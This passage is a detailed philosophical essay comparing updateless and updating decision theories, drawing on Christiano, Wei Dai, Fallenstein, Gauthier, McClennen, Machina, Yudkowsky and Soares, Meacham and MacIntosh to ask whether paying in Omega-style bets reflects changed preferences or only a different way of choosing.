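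Christiano believes that his altruistic preferences are roughly stable but his indexical preferences are not. His indexical preferences are about what will happen to *him*, and who counts as "him" changes as he learns more. His altruistic preferences stay stable partly because he is not sure that the world he sees is the real one. An altruist who sees an empty box may exist only in the predictor's calculations, in which case leaving the small box could give $10,000 to a real person. An agent who took this doubt to the extreme would never rule out any world, and causal, evidential and updateless theories would all recommend the same acts. Christiano's position is somewhere between that extreme and ordinary confidence that the world he sees is real.

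In this defence of stable altruism, doubt about whether one's world is real favours the updateless choice only if one also has suitable beliefs about how the simulation affects the world outside it. As a commenter pointed out, someone who suspects they are in a simulation must also ask what it is for. A different predictor might be running it, one that rewards people who *take* the small box, and the altruist would then do best to take it.

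Christiano thinks it is not obvious what a person should do in front of the empty box, because it is not obvious what the person wants. He no longer finds updating plausible as a basic principle of choice, but he also does not think that wanting to avoid a change of preferences gives much reason to leave the $1,000. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, part of which appears on LessWrong as *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he agreed that the dispute about updatelessness is largely semantic.

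### Building a selfish agent

Wei Dai had reached the same connection between selfishness and updating in 2011, by asking how one would build a selfish agent. *Where do selfish values come from?* considers three designs:

- The agent's utility depends on its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that maximizes the reward it receives through its inputs.
- The agent's utility depends on the world and never changes, but its designers have built in a detailed description of the agent, so that it always favours the individual who fits the description.
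- The agent's utility depends on the world and changes as the agent learns. It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

The design with shrinking concern is the purest case of the reversed claim. In Nesov's bet with a fair coin, an updateless agent of this design at first cares about how it fares on both heads and tails. When it sees tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads. It never revises the prior, so it values paying at ½ × (−$100) = −$50 and refuses, just as an updating agent does. This reverses the construction in the last section, where we gave an updating agent enough sympathy to make it choose like an updateless one.

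This design also suggests how an agent that did not start out selfish could become selfish. Each person perceives many things in a way that nobody else quite does, so after enough observations they care only about themselves. Taken literally, this is too extreme, since people still care about friends who don't see what they see. Dai meant it to explain only the selfish part of human values.

Dai doubted that the design with a fixed self-description could apply to humans, because nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain. A commenter replied that a goal can point to its owner without describing them, much as an address in a computer's memory picks out whatever data that computer stores there. This explains how a newborn could be selfish. But if we copy the computer and let the copies change, the same address picks out different data on each machine. Such a pointer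 is an indexical preference, and it produces the same conflict that Christiano's copies have.

Dai described that conflict in reply to another reader. In the example, an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy will choose between taking one unit of pleasure for itself and giving two units to the other copy. The original wants the chooser to give the two units, but a chooser who is also an egoist will take the one. The original therefore has a reason to turn itself into a different kind of agent before the copying. Dai left open whether a person in this position should freeze their present values or rewind them to an earlier state. In a later comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai was still undecided but allowed that updating may be correct for those who have indexical values.

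### If probabilities measure concern

The reversed claim follows more quickly if, as Dai suggests, the prior measures how much an agent cares about each world. Scott Garrabrant holds such a view. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* explains that giving a coin a 90% chance of landing heads means caring nine times as much about the possible futures in which it lands heads as about those in which it lands tails. On this view, all possible worlds are equally real. Seeing tails cannot reveal that the heads world is unreal, so an agent that now gives it no weight has stopped caring about it.

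Garrabrant defended the idea in 2014 in an imaginary dialogue. One speaker denies that some worlds exist to a greater degree than others, but cares more about worlds with simple laws. The other asks how such a person could expect anything to happen. The first replies that they prepare for simple events because their actions matter more to them in those cases, and asks how this differs from expecting those events.

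A commenter questioned where these weights could have come from. Evolution adapted animals to the environment they actually lived in, which would not have led them to care about every simple world. If that is right, human concern was already "updated" before anyone observed anything. *PSA*, a 2026 post on how to weigh possible realities, argues more generally that probabilities should not depend entirely on what we prefer. The argument from caring is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that only one world is real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one it is.

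### Updating as indifference

Benya Fallenstein, the co-author of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, gave the reversed claim a formula in 2014, and then argued against it. Let e(*w*, π) equal 1 if, when the agent follows policy π in world *w*, someone exists there who consciously makes the agent's present observation. Otherwise it equals 0. An agent that updates in the most direct way chooses the policy with the highest value of

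Σ P(*w*) e(*w*, π) U(*w*, π) ÷ Σ P(*w*) e(*w*, π)

The top line adds up utility over the worlds that fit the observation, and the bottom line rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. What Fallenstein called the pseudo-Bayesian rule keeps only the top line:

Σ P(*w*) e(*w*, π) U(*w*, π)

An agent following this rule never changes its probabilities. It assigns utility zero to every world where it does not exist as an observer, whatever else happens there.

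When the agent's existence does not depend on its choice, the denominator is the same for every policy, so leaving it out does not change how the policies rank. In these ordinary cases, updating and indifference to the excluded worlds lead to the same acts.

They also lead to the same bad act in the following case. Omega wakes an agent in the year 2100 and hands it a button. Pressing it costs the agent $1 and does nothing else. (Fallenstein's version had a much harsher penalty.) Omega explains that it gives the agent the button only if humanity has survived and Omega predicted that the agent would press, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that the agent would not. Omega would have woken the agent whatever it predicted.

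Suppose that survival and extinction were equally likely, that Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time, and that the survival of humanity is worth 1,000,000 to the agent, with a dollar worth 1. The policies have these values:

| Way of evaluating the policy | Press | Do not press |
|---|---|---|
| Updateless, counting every world | 499,999.5 | 500,000 |
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 494,999.5 | 5,000 |
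| Updating | 989,999 | 10,000 |

The updateless agent does not press, because its policy has no effect on whether humanity survives and pressing only loses it a dollar half the time. The pseudo-Bayesian agent presses because then it will probably hold the button in a world where humanity survived. It counts this as an enormous gain, although it has changed only which worlds it ignores.

Straightforward updating leads to the same mistake. Fallenstein concluded that attempts to update in cases like this are hopeless and that one should use an updateless theory instead. This is too strong if it is meant to cover every kind of updating. A causal agent that has updated can reason that humanity's fate is already settled, so pressing would only cost it a dollar. The mistake arises when an agent both updates and treats its own policy as evidence about which world it is in.

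Fallenstein also objected that adding the same number to the utility of every world can change what the pseudo-Bayesian rule recommends. Ordinarily this affects no choice, because only the differences between utilities matter. But this rule also needs a utility for not existing, which Fallenstein's formula sets at zero. Suppose that Omega will create an agent only if it predicts that the agent would press a certain button. If the agent's world would have utility 5, pressing scores 5 and not pressing scores 0, so the agent presses. If we subtract 10 from the utility of every world, pressing scores −5 and not pressing still scores 0, so the agent does not press. Ordinary updating doesn't determine which scale to use.

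Choosing a different scale would not help with the dollar button. Under either policy, the agent holds the button in worlds with a total probability of one half. Adding any number to all the utilities therefore raises both pseudo-Bayesian totals by half that number, and pressing still has the higher total.

Transparent Newcomb also has the problem of scale, because the person's policy affects whether anyone sees an empty box. Suppose the person would leave the small box if the large one were full, and let *b* be the utility of seeing an empty box and leaving with nothing. Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, taking the small box when the large one is empty scores 0.99 × (*b* + 1,000), and leaving it scores 0.01 × *b*. Taking it scores higher only if *b* is above about −1,010, so someone with a lower *b* would leave the money. After ordinary updating, taking it is worth *b* + 1,000 and leaving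 it is worth *b*, so taking it is better whatever *b* is.

Losing all concern for the excluded worlds is therefore equivalent to updating in Nesov's bet, but not in the example Christiano used to explain the idea. He mentions preferences about one's own existence as a subtlety that leaves his main point intact. That may be true if he means only that the person's later choice conflicts with their earlier wishes, but it is false if he means that we can fully describe updating as a loss of concern.

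Fallenstein allowed that an agent might really have the preferences that the pseudo-Bayesian rule describes. Such an agent should press the dollar button, because that is what it would want. But it could not care even about a version of itself that had been identical to it until five seconds earlier and then did not receive the button. Fallenstein thought it unlikely that any reader had preferences like that.

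### Learning which world is actual

The natural reply is that the refuser always cared about what actually happens and has merely learned what that is. Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of updateless theories, defends a version of this reply. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) says that the counterfactual world "simply doesn't exist" and that one's beliefs should not be adjusted to suit one's values or decision theory. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* adds that a person's earlier and later selves mostly share their values and differ in their evidence. In transparent Newcomb, both selves want the money. The later self can see that leaving the small box will not bring it any, and it is not at fault if the earlier self failed to commit it to leaving the box.

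Dai has replied that if the two selves have the same goal, and the later one knows more about which world is real, it is puzzling that the earlier one would want to override its decision. People are usually glad to let someone choose for them if that person shares their aims and is better informed. The earlier self's wish to interfere is easy to understand if updating has changed the goal.

But people can have reason to avoid information, or to limit how they use it, without any change in their goals. A shopkeeper may prefer not to know the combination to the shop's safe, because robbers who know that the shopkeeper can't open it have no reason to make threats. Learning the combination would put the shopkeeper in more danger, but the shopkeeper would still want the same things. Similarly, Omega rewards people for what they would do on tails, and someone who updates will do something that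 Omega does not reward. Dai's puzzle shows that the earlier self has an interest in how the later self chooses, but not that the two have different goals.

A better test is whether the two selves ever rank fully described histories differently. In the button case they do. In one history A loses $1 and B gains $2, and in another neither gains or loses anything. The person prefers the first history before the copying, and a selfish A prefers the second after seeing the letter. Both know all the relevant facts about each history, so A's new information cannot account for the difference. The person's preferences have therefore changed, unless they only ever cared about "me", whoever that turned out to be.

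Christiano replies that either his preferences change, or they stay fixed but contain a notion such as "the real me" whose meaning changes, and "it all amounts to the same thing". This seems right for copies. A and B could each say that they want what is best for "me", but they would want different things, and the original wanted both to do well.

In Nesov's bet, the two selves can agree about every single history. Both would rather keep the $100 if the coin landed tails and receive the $10,000 if it landed heads. They differ only over pairs of histories, one for each way the coin could land, because the later self no longer counts the heads history. The refuser's preferences have therefore changed if preferences are about such pairs. If they are about whichever history actually happens, the refuser has the same preferences as before and more knowledge.

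"The actual world" does not change its meaning the way "me" does when someone is copied. If only one world is real, the refuser uses those words for the same world before and after the toss, and has only learned more about it. Christiano's answer therefore works for selfish copies but not for a single person facing Omega's coin. To extend it, he would need a further premise, such as Dai's suggestion that all possible worlds are real or Christiano's own doubt about whether ours is. Anyone who accepts such a premise must also accept that people's preferences change all the time in ordinary situations. For example, when the walker's barometer reads low, the walker would stop caring whether they would have enjoyed their walk had it read high.

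## The view that choosing a policy leaves preferences unchanged

The payer and the refuser may want exactly the same things, both before and after the toss, and differ only in how they choose. Philosophers defended similar views about cooperation and planning long before anyone wrote about Omega. The best known comes from David Gauthier, who argued that someone who cares only about their own interests can have good reason to stop choosing whichever act best serves those interests.

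Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, asked whether egoism is irrational. He used "egoist" broadly, for anyone whose values have no necessary link to other people's, so even someone with charitable interests could count. An egoist does well by maximizing as long as their surroundings do not respond to how they choose. A shopper in a competitive market, for example, faces the same prices whatever they buy. The egoist does badly by maximizing among people who adapt their own choices to what they expect the egoist to do. Gauthier blamed this on the egoist's "maximizing principle of choice", not on the egoist's values. His contrast resembles the one between the walker, whose policy does not affect the weather, and the person facing Omega, whose policy affects what Omega does.

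### Constrained maximization

Gauthier applied the idea to the one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect and neither choice influences the other. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each player faces this table:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, although both could have had 2 by cooperating.

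Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, compared two dispositions people might have in such a game. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the highest payoff, and so defects. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. If people can tell each other's dispositions, two constrained maximizers get 2 each, whereas a straightforward maximizer gets 1 against anybody, because nobody will cooperate with them. Someone who wanted only high payoffs and could choose their disposition would therefore become a constrained maximizer.

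Gauthier also discussed at length what happens when people misjudge each other. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers, and that two of them recognise each other 90% of the time and otherwise both defect. Suppose also that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for a cooperator 10% of the time. The average payoffs are then:

- constrained: ½ × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) + ½ × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 1.4
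- straightforward: ½ × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) + ½ × 1 = 1.1

If the second kind of mistake happens 40% of the time, the averages become 1.25 and 1.4, and it is better to be a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier's argument works only if people are fairly good at reading one another, much as the argument for paying works only if Omega is a fairly good predictor.

When a constrained maximizer meets someone who is about to cooperate, they settle for 2 although they could get 3 by defecting. Gauthier does not suppose that they have come to prefer 2. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh quotes a passage in which Gauthier describes a person who decides "on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds". MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* (1989) collects many such passages, including Gauthier's denial that constrained maximization is straightforward maximization "in its most effective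 disguise".

The denial that constrained maximizers are straightforward maximizers in disguise matters because a clever straightforward maximizer often cooperates too. If two people play a fixed number of rounds, both kinds of player may begin by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. In the final round, the straightforward maximizer defects because there is no future cooperation to protect, while the constrained maximizer still cooperates if they expect the other player to be constrained as well. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 1988) draws this contrast and also describes a game in which it disappears. If a referee lets each player revise their announced choice until neither wants to change it, nobody can get away with defecting alone. Straightforward maximizers then cooperate as well, and constrained maximizers really would be straightforward maximizers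 in disguise.

Gauthier expected that a good upbringing would make people feel guilty about defecting, but he kept such feelings out of the argument, with good reason. Suppose that cooperating with another cooperator gave each player a satisfaction worth 1.5. Mutual cooperation would then be worth 3.5, which is more than the 3 for exploiting the other player, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. McClennen similarly points out that prisoners who would rather both serve short sentences than go free at the other's expense do not face the standard problem. If the payoffs include everything the players care about, anyone who cooperates in a true prisoner's dilemma has the preferences in the table but is not choosing by them in the usual way. MacIntosh nonetheless thinks Gauthier's theory works better if the disposition to cooperate is a new preference for cooperating, because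 he doubts that keeping to it would otherwise be rational.

Gauthier later gave up the idea of constraint. According to a review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues in his late essays that the orthodox maximizing theory is mistaken and that people who interact should aim at Pareto-optimal results. On this later view, cooperators use a different standard for choosing, rather than holding back from what rationality would otherwise recommend, and their payoffs are unchanged.

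### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen applied a similar idea to one person at different times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both he and Gauthier hold that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, even when it calls for an act that does not serve them best. Both accept that someone who did well to plan on drinking Kavka's toxin ought to drink it.

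A dieter named Irene shows how resolute choice works. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, uses her to explain McClennen's theory. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up when the time comes. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut in advance. She values the three results differently at the two times:

| | Sticks to the diet | Has her jaw wired shut | Abandons the diet |
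|---|---|---|---|
| Irene when she plans | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when she is due to diet | 3 | 1 | 5 |

A myopic Irene plans to diet, cancels her dentist appointment to have her jaw wired, and then gives up the diet, which is the worst result by her earlier standards. A sophisticated Irene predicts this and has her jaw wired. A resolute Irene skips the dentist and sticks to the diet because that was her plan. Both the earlier and the later Irene prefer being resolute to having the wire. The earlier Irene rates the two options 5 and 4, and the later Irene rates them 3 and 1. McClennen's practical case for resoluteness is that the plan is worth keeping to by the standards of both selves, since each would be worse off if they could not rely on it.

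Verbeek (2007), in *Justifying Rational Choice*, sets out three conditions on planning that McClennen used to tell these approaches apart:

- Dynamic consistency: if a plan is acceptable at the start, carrying on with it is acceptable later.
- Agreement between one decision and many: the agent aims at the same result whether it settles everything at once or decides in stages.
- Separability: carrying on with a plan is acceptable only if the agent would choose the same course as a brand new plan from that point, as if nothing had happened before.

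An agent whose preferences shift as Irene's do cannot meet all of these conditions. The myopic Irene violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated Irene violates the condition that a series of decisions should lead to the same result as a single decision, because she would have picked the diet if she could have settled the matter with one choice. McClennen rejects separability, which allows the resolute Irene to treat having made a plan, and what she avoided by making it, as relevant to what she does now.

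McClennen does not describe the resolute Irene as wanting to give up her diet but sticking to it anyway. According to Piper, he holds that planning produces a rule that governs later choices and "shapes the agent's preferences accordingly". McClennen wrote in 1988 that a rational agent never acts against the preferences it has among actions at the time of choice, so calling it a "constrained" maximizer is perhaps misleading. On his account, the agent fails to maximize only its preferences among outcomes "separably considered", meaning apart from the plan that led to them. He added that preferences that vary with the context can be useful and hence rational, and acknowledged that most writers had thought otherwise.

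These passages count against a clean division between following a plan and acquiring a preference. Because of her plan, McClennen's Irene prefers dieting to giving up when the time comes. The plan has changed her preference between the two acts, though she may still value the result of giving up at 5 and the result of dieting at 3, considered apart from the plan. McClennen therefore supports the claim that a plan can leave one's ranking of outcomes unchanged, but not the stronger claim that it leaves all of one's preferences unchanged.

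McClennen's practical defence is also hard to apply to Nesov's bet, which differs from Irene's case in two ways. Irene's later self gains from the plan because it spares her the wire, whereas the gains of someone who pays on tails would all have gone to a counterfactual self. The payer also never made a plan, since Omega explains the game only after the toss. On the missing plan, the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* is relevant, because Piper quotes a footnote there in which McClennen allows that what one *would* have resolved to do, had one considered the matter, may be relevant to what one should do now. Someone who accepts that has moved from keeping plans to something very like updateless choice.

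### A mother who will not toss again

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives an example of an unchanged preference that takes into account possibilities that never came about. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either one outright. She tosses, and Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that she said she preferred a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, telling him that he has had his chance.

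The mother's preference violates ordinary expected utility theory if the only outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat". The expected utility of a toss is the average of these two outcomes, so the toss cannot be better than both. We can still write down a preference like hers. Let *p* be the chance, as things stood at the beginning, that Abigail gets the treat, and let the mother value a procedure at

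1 + 4*p*(1 − *p*)

Giving the treat directly to either child is then worth 1, and a single fair toss is worth 2. Benjamin's proposal, that the mother toss again only if he loses, gives Abigail a one-in-four chance and is worth 1.75. The mother prefers a single toss to Benjamin's scheme both before and after the coin lands.

If she instead started afresh once Abigail had won, handing over the treat would be worth 1 and another toss would be worth 2. She would keep tossing and never hand over the treat. Benjamin's argument works only on a parent who treats each stage as a new problem. Machina replied similarly to economists who thought that anyone with such preferences must be dynamically inconsistent. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) reports his view that their arguments assume a version of the separability that such people reject. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity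 and Dynamic Consistency*, note that this debate has mostly concerned attitudes to risk and ambiguity, and extend it to preferences for fairness.

Like the mother, the payer doesn't change their mind when the coin lands, and has a policy that takes account of how it might have landed. But the mother's preference is steady because it covers the whole tree of possibilities from the start. The payer's equivalent would be whole-prior preferences. So Machina's example supports the claim that an agent can follow a policy without a change of preference, but it does not show that the agent's preferences were of the ordinary kind, concerned only with how the actual world goes.

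The mother can also be treated as an ordinary maximizer if the outcomes are described more fully. "Abigail wins the treat in a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail is simply given it", and the mother may value the first more highly. A second toss would then add nothing, because the first was already fair. This description seems natural because Benjamin did have a chance in the actual world. A similar description is much less natural for the payer, because the tails world would have to be better on account of $10,000 that nobody received.

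### Updateless theories

Like Gauthier and McClennen, some updateless theorists hold that only the way of choosing differs. One version of their view is functional decision theory, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes as a generalization of Dai's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from the fact that two things can depend on the same calculation without influencing each other. If one working calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will another on the far side of the universe. The same relation holds between an agent and a good predictor's model of that agent. A functional decision theorist therefore asks what would happen if their decision procedure had a different output, and lets the prediction change along with the act.

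One of their examples is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy will take the hitchhiker to the city only in return for $1,000 on arrival, and has no way to enforce the payment. Being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, paying only makes the hitchhiker poorer, so causal and evidential agents don't pay. If the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises, the policies have these values:

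- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- do not pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

Agents that follow functional decision theory pay. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, such agents act "as they would have ideally precommitted to act" and need no contract or foresight to do so.

They are explicit that the dispute is not about values. They write the expected utility of an act *a*, after observations *x*, in a form that all three theories share:

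EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome, and the arrow means "if the agent did *a*, the outcome would be *o*". Evidential, causal and functional theorists interpret the arrow differently but do not change U. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who says that decision theories should be seen as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated" and not as competing theories of value.

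Joyce's remark fits the hitchhiker better than it fits the payer. The hitchhiker in the city has received the ride, and paying belongs to a pattern of behaviour that has actually served them well. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* takes the theory's general standard to be that a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent. When the coin lands tails, the pattern of paying counts as good only from a perspective that treats heads as still possible, and the agent no longer believes that it is.

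Yudkowsky would not regard this as a defect. In an online discussion about whether updateless agents have reason to fear information, he replied that such an agent learns as much as any other. It responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted in that branch of events, so new information never makes it stop coordinating with its counterfactual selves. It may fail to do what is best for its own branch, but in his view that was never the right principle of choice. The updateless agent therefore has no local preference to overrule when it pays.

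Nesov describes an updateless decision differently, as one that belongs to an agent that knows less. Faced with Omega, the person who has seen tails follows this more ignorant agent's decision instead of working out the best act for themselves. Their heads self would follow the same decision, so the two selves' acts are coordinated. The person then has to decide whom to follow rather than what to do, and can settle this by considering what sort of agent it is before looking at what it recommends.

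Nesov's picture explains how the payer can know that the coin landed tails and still act on a decision that ignores it. But it also makes the claim that preferences stay the same somewhat harder to defend. Nesov warns that an agent which forgets too much may be unable to work out any policy, and may have no clear version of the original preferences left. He also allows the shared agent to pursue a somewhat different version of them, provided that those who follow that agent would still approve. This makes no difference in simple bets for money, because someone who forgets how a coin landed still knows what a dollar is worth to them, but someone who forgot everything they had learned might no longer know what they wanted.

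### Cohesive decision theory

Christopher Meacham, working in academic philosophy, reached a similar theory by asking what follows if agents cannot bind themselves in advance. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to philosophers who excuse a decision theory for leading people to disaster on the ground that they would have been fine if only they could have tied their own hands. In his view this merely says that they would have done better in some other situation. He proposes a rule that tells agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to. It ranks complete strategies by

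CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × iu(*w*)

where ic gives the agent's initial probabilities, iu gives its initial utilities, and *S* is the proposition that the agent acts on a given strategy. Meacham calls this cohesive decision theory. In the evidential version, ic(*w* : *S*) is the initial probability of world *w* given *S*, and paying Omega comes out at $4,950 as before. In a causal version, paying wins only if following the strategy would causally affect Omega's prediction.

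Meacham stresses that his rule needs no willpower, foresight or earlier plan, which sets it apart from McClennen's. The post *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* draws a general distinction between resoluteness, which concerns how an agent relates to a plan it has made, and updatelessness, which concerns the standpoint from which it selects a policy. Someone who meets Omega without warning has no plan to be resolute about, but can still ask which strategy looks best from the initial standpoint.

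Meacham's formula also separates two things that the translation combines, the agent's initial probabilities and its initial utilities. He gives a second version that uses the agent's *current* utilities with its best estimate of its initial probabilities. The two versions disagree when an agent's values have really changed. Take a person who once cared only about the happiness of sentient beings and now cares only about money. Under the first version, this person keeps promoting happiness, while under the second they pursue money, using the strategy that would have looked best for making money under their initial probabilities. Such a person would pay Omega for the sake of a goal they did not have at the start, so keeping the old prior is not the same as keeping the old goals.

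This works because Meacham assumes that probabilities and utilities are separate features of the agent, and that utilities measure how much the agent values a possibility. Someone who thinks that an agent's choices alone determine its probabilities and utilities could still move the initial probabilities into the utilities. But they would then have to call the person's attachment to an old prior a "value", even though the person kept it when everything they cared about was replaced.

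Some readers asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities rather than its current ones. He answered that if "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, the question assumes that his theory is wrong. If it means something else, the theory should be judged by whether its verdicts in particular cases are right. He left open what the initial probabilities are. They might be the first ones the agent ever had, though he found that arbitrary, or the ones it should have had with no evidence.

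### The argument that nothing has changed

With these theories in hand, we can state the case for unchanged preferences exactly. It compares the person before the toss with an updateless payer and an updating refuser who have both seen tails:

| | Before the toss | Payer after tails | Refuser after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of belief in heads | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of losing $100 on tails | −100 | −100 | −100 |
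| Utility of gaining $10,000 on heads | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Weight on heads when choosing | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Value of paying | 4,950 | 4,950 | −100 |

The utilities are the same in all three columns, so the table shows no change in what either person wants. Learning the result changes what both people believe and the weights that the refuser uses in choosing. On this view, Christiano is wrong about the refuser, and those who credit the payer with a special sympathy are also wrong.

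The payer's other behaviour fits this description. Suppose that after tails someone offers the payer a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Buying it costs 10 cents in the tails world and does nothing in the heads world, where nobody makes the offer. Even with half the weight on heads, buying is worth ½ × (−$0.10) = −5 cents, so the payer declines. The payer will also tell a friend that the coin landed tails, and will plan the rest of the month with $100 less. If Omega waived the payment and guaranteed that this didn't affect what it would have done on heads, the payer would gladly keep the money. So the payer does not believe the coin landed heads and has not come to value giving money to Omega for its own sake.

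All this is also true of an updating agent with the right sympathy weight. It believes that the coin landed tails, turns down the ticket, and does not want to pay when its counterfactual self would not benefit. The argument therefore refutes some crude accounts of how the payer's preferences might have changed, but not the account in terms of sympathy.

The two descriptions assign different utilities to the tails world if the payer pays. For the policy follower, that world has utility −100, which is worse than the 0 for refusing. For the sympathetic agent, who also counts the payoff on heads, it has utility 9,900. Paying therefore gives the sympathetic agent the result it prefers, whereas the policy follower pays even though it prefers the result of refusing, because the best policy includes paying.

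### Two meanings of "preference"

Whether this disagreement is real depends on what a preference is. Many economists treat a preference as a disposition to choose. In that sense, the refuser's preference reverses on tails and the payer's does not. A refuser who becomes a payer has changed their preferences, because they are now disposed to choose differently. Under this definition, choosing a policy leaves preferences unchanged if the agent has always been updateless, but not if it converts.

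Gauthier saw that he could not base his argument on this meaning. If cooperation *reveals* a preference for cooperating, then anyone who takes 2 when they could have had 3 must have preferred the 2, and the payoff table misstated their preferences. In another passage that MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier says he wants to weaken the "demand that rational choice reveal preference", because people can also make "a choice about how to make choices". Yet he also defined utility as a measure of present preference, and rationality as the maximal satisfaction of present preferences. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the preferences are about outcomes and exist independently of what the person is disposed to do.

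A preference in this other sense is the agent's evaluation of how good or bad an outcome is. Meacham's utilities are of this kind. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg argue against the usual alternative. They deny that we can learn what utilities are from theorems that derive them from preferences. If evaluations are real psychological states, the policy follower who regrets the lost $100 and the sympathetic agent who thinks it well spent have different preferences, even if they would choose the same way in every bet. The policy follower could then adopt updateless choice without valuing any outcome differently.

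But agents can evaluate gambles as well as outcomes. The mother values a fair procedure, and the payer ranks a policy with a 50% chance of $10,000 above a policy that yields nothing. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether such attitudes to uncertain prospects help define an agent's ultimate ends, or matter only because of the outcomes the prospects may lead to. If the payer values the prospect for its own sake, then paying on tails serves something they still care about. But they then have whole-prior preferences, so payer and refuser differ in their ends after all.

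The view that only the way of choosing differs therefore requires the payer to value the prospect purely as a means to good outcomes, as the refuser does, and to keep ranking policies by it after one of those outcomes has become impossible. On tails, such a payer hands over $100 while believing that this makes the only world that exists worse by their own standards.

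## The view that a commitment without new preferences is irrational to keep

Duncan MacIntosh denies that a rational person could hand over the $100 while still preferring, on balance, to keep it. He thinks a person who pays rationally must have come to want something new. Other critics agree that paying is irrational for someone whose preferences have not changed, but not all of them think the person should change preferences.

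### Mechanism or preference

MacIntosh developed his argument against Gauthier, whose constrained maximizers cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma with anyone they expect to cooperate in return. Gauthier attributed this cooperation to a disposition, but his descriptions of it conflict. MacIntosh considers two things the disposition might be.

The disposition might be a permanent mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes people cooperate regardless of what they prefer at the time. It could be rational for them to install it, because others with the same mechanism will then cooperate with them. But the cooperation itself would be no more rational than a reflex, and hardly voluntary.

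Alternatively, the disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. Cooperating is then voluntary and rational, but it is no longer constrained, because the agents are doing what they most want. MacIntosh thinks there is no third possibility, since an act either expresses the agent's preferences at the time or does not.

We can calculate how strong the new preference must be. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gets 3 for exploiting a cooperator and 2 for cooperating with one. If cooperating with a like-minded player has an extra value *c*, it is worth 2 + *c*, so *c* must be greater than 1. A player who is unsure about the other needs a stronger preference. Suppose that the other player shares the preference and will cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise will defect. Cooperating is then better if

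*p*(2 + *c*) > 3*p* + (1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *c* > 1/*p*. A player who is 90% confident needs a *c* above 1.11, and one who is 50% confident needs a *c* above 2.

Two people who acquire this preference and recognise it in each other each get 2 by the original payoffs instead of 1. Their original preferences therefore give each of them a reason to acquire the new one. Once they have it, they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and MacIntosh thinks a rational person can cooperate only by changing the game in this way.

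MacIntosh rejects several proposals that don't require players to acquire new preferences. McClennen's resolute agents cooperate because they resolved to, and on one reading of the economist Amartya Sen, players should act *as if* they preferred to cooperate. In each case, MacIntosh says, the player still prefers on balance to defect, and the proposal gives no reason not to. People who are psychologically unable to acquire the new preference can at best install the mechanism, and their cooperation will not be rational.

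The dilemma assumes that a rational act is one that best satisfies the agent's present preferences. Gauthier accepted this definition, so the argument works against him. Yudkowsky and Soares do not accept the definition in this form. They can say that a payer acts voluntarily and for the reason that the best policy includes paying. MacIntosh fairly asks why anyone would act on that reason, but his question does not show that the payer must be acting on reflex.

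### The deterrence dilemma

Gregory Kavka, who devised the toxin puzzle, also devised a case that is harder for Gauthier to handle. The leader of a nuclear power wants to minimize harm to everyone. An enemy who can see through a bluff will probably attack unless the leader sincerely intends to retaliate. But if the enemy attacks anyway, retaliating will only add to the harm.

Suppose an attack causes 100 units of harm and retaliation adds another 100. The chance of an attack is 50% if the leader doesn't intend to retaliate and 1% if the leader does. The expected harm is then 50 without the intention and 0.01 × 200 = 2 with it. The leader therefore has a strong reason to form the intention but, once an attack has happened, no reason to carry it out.

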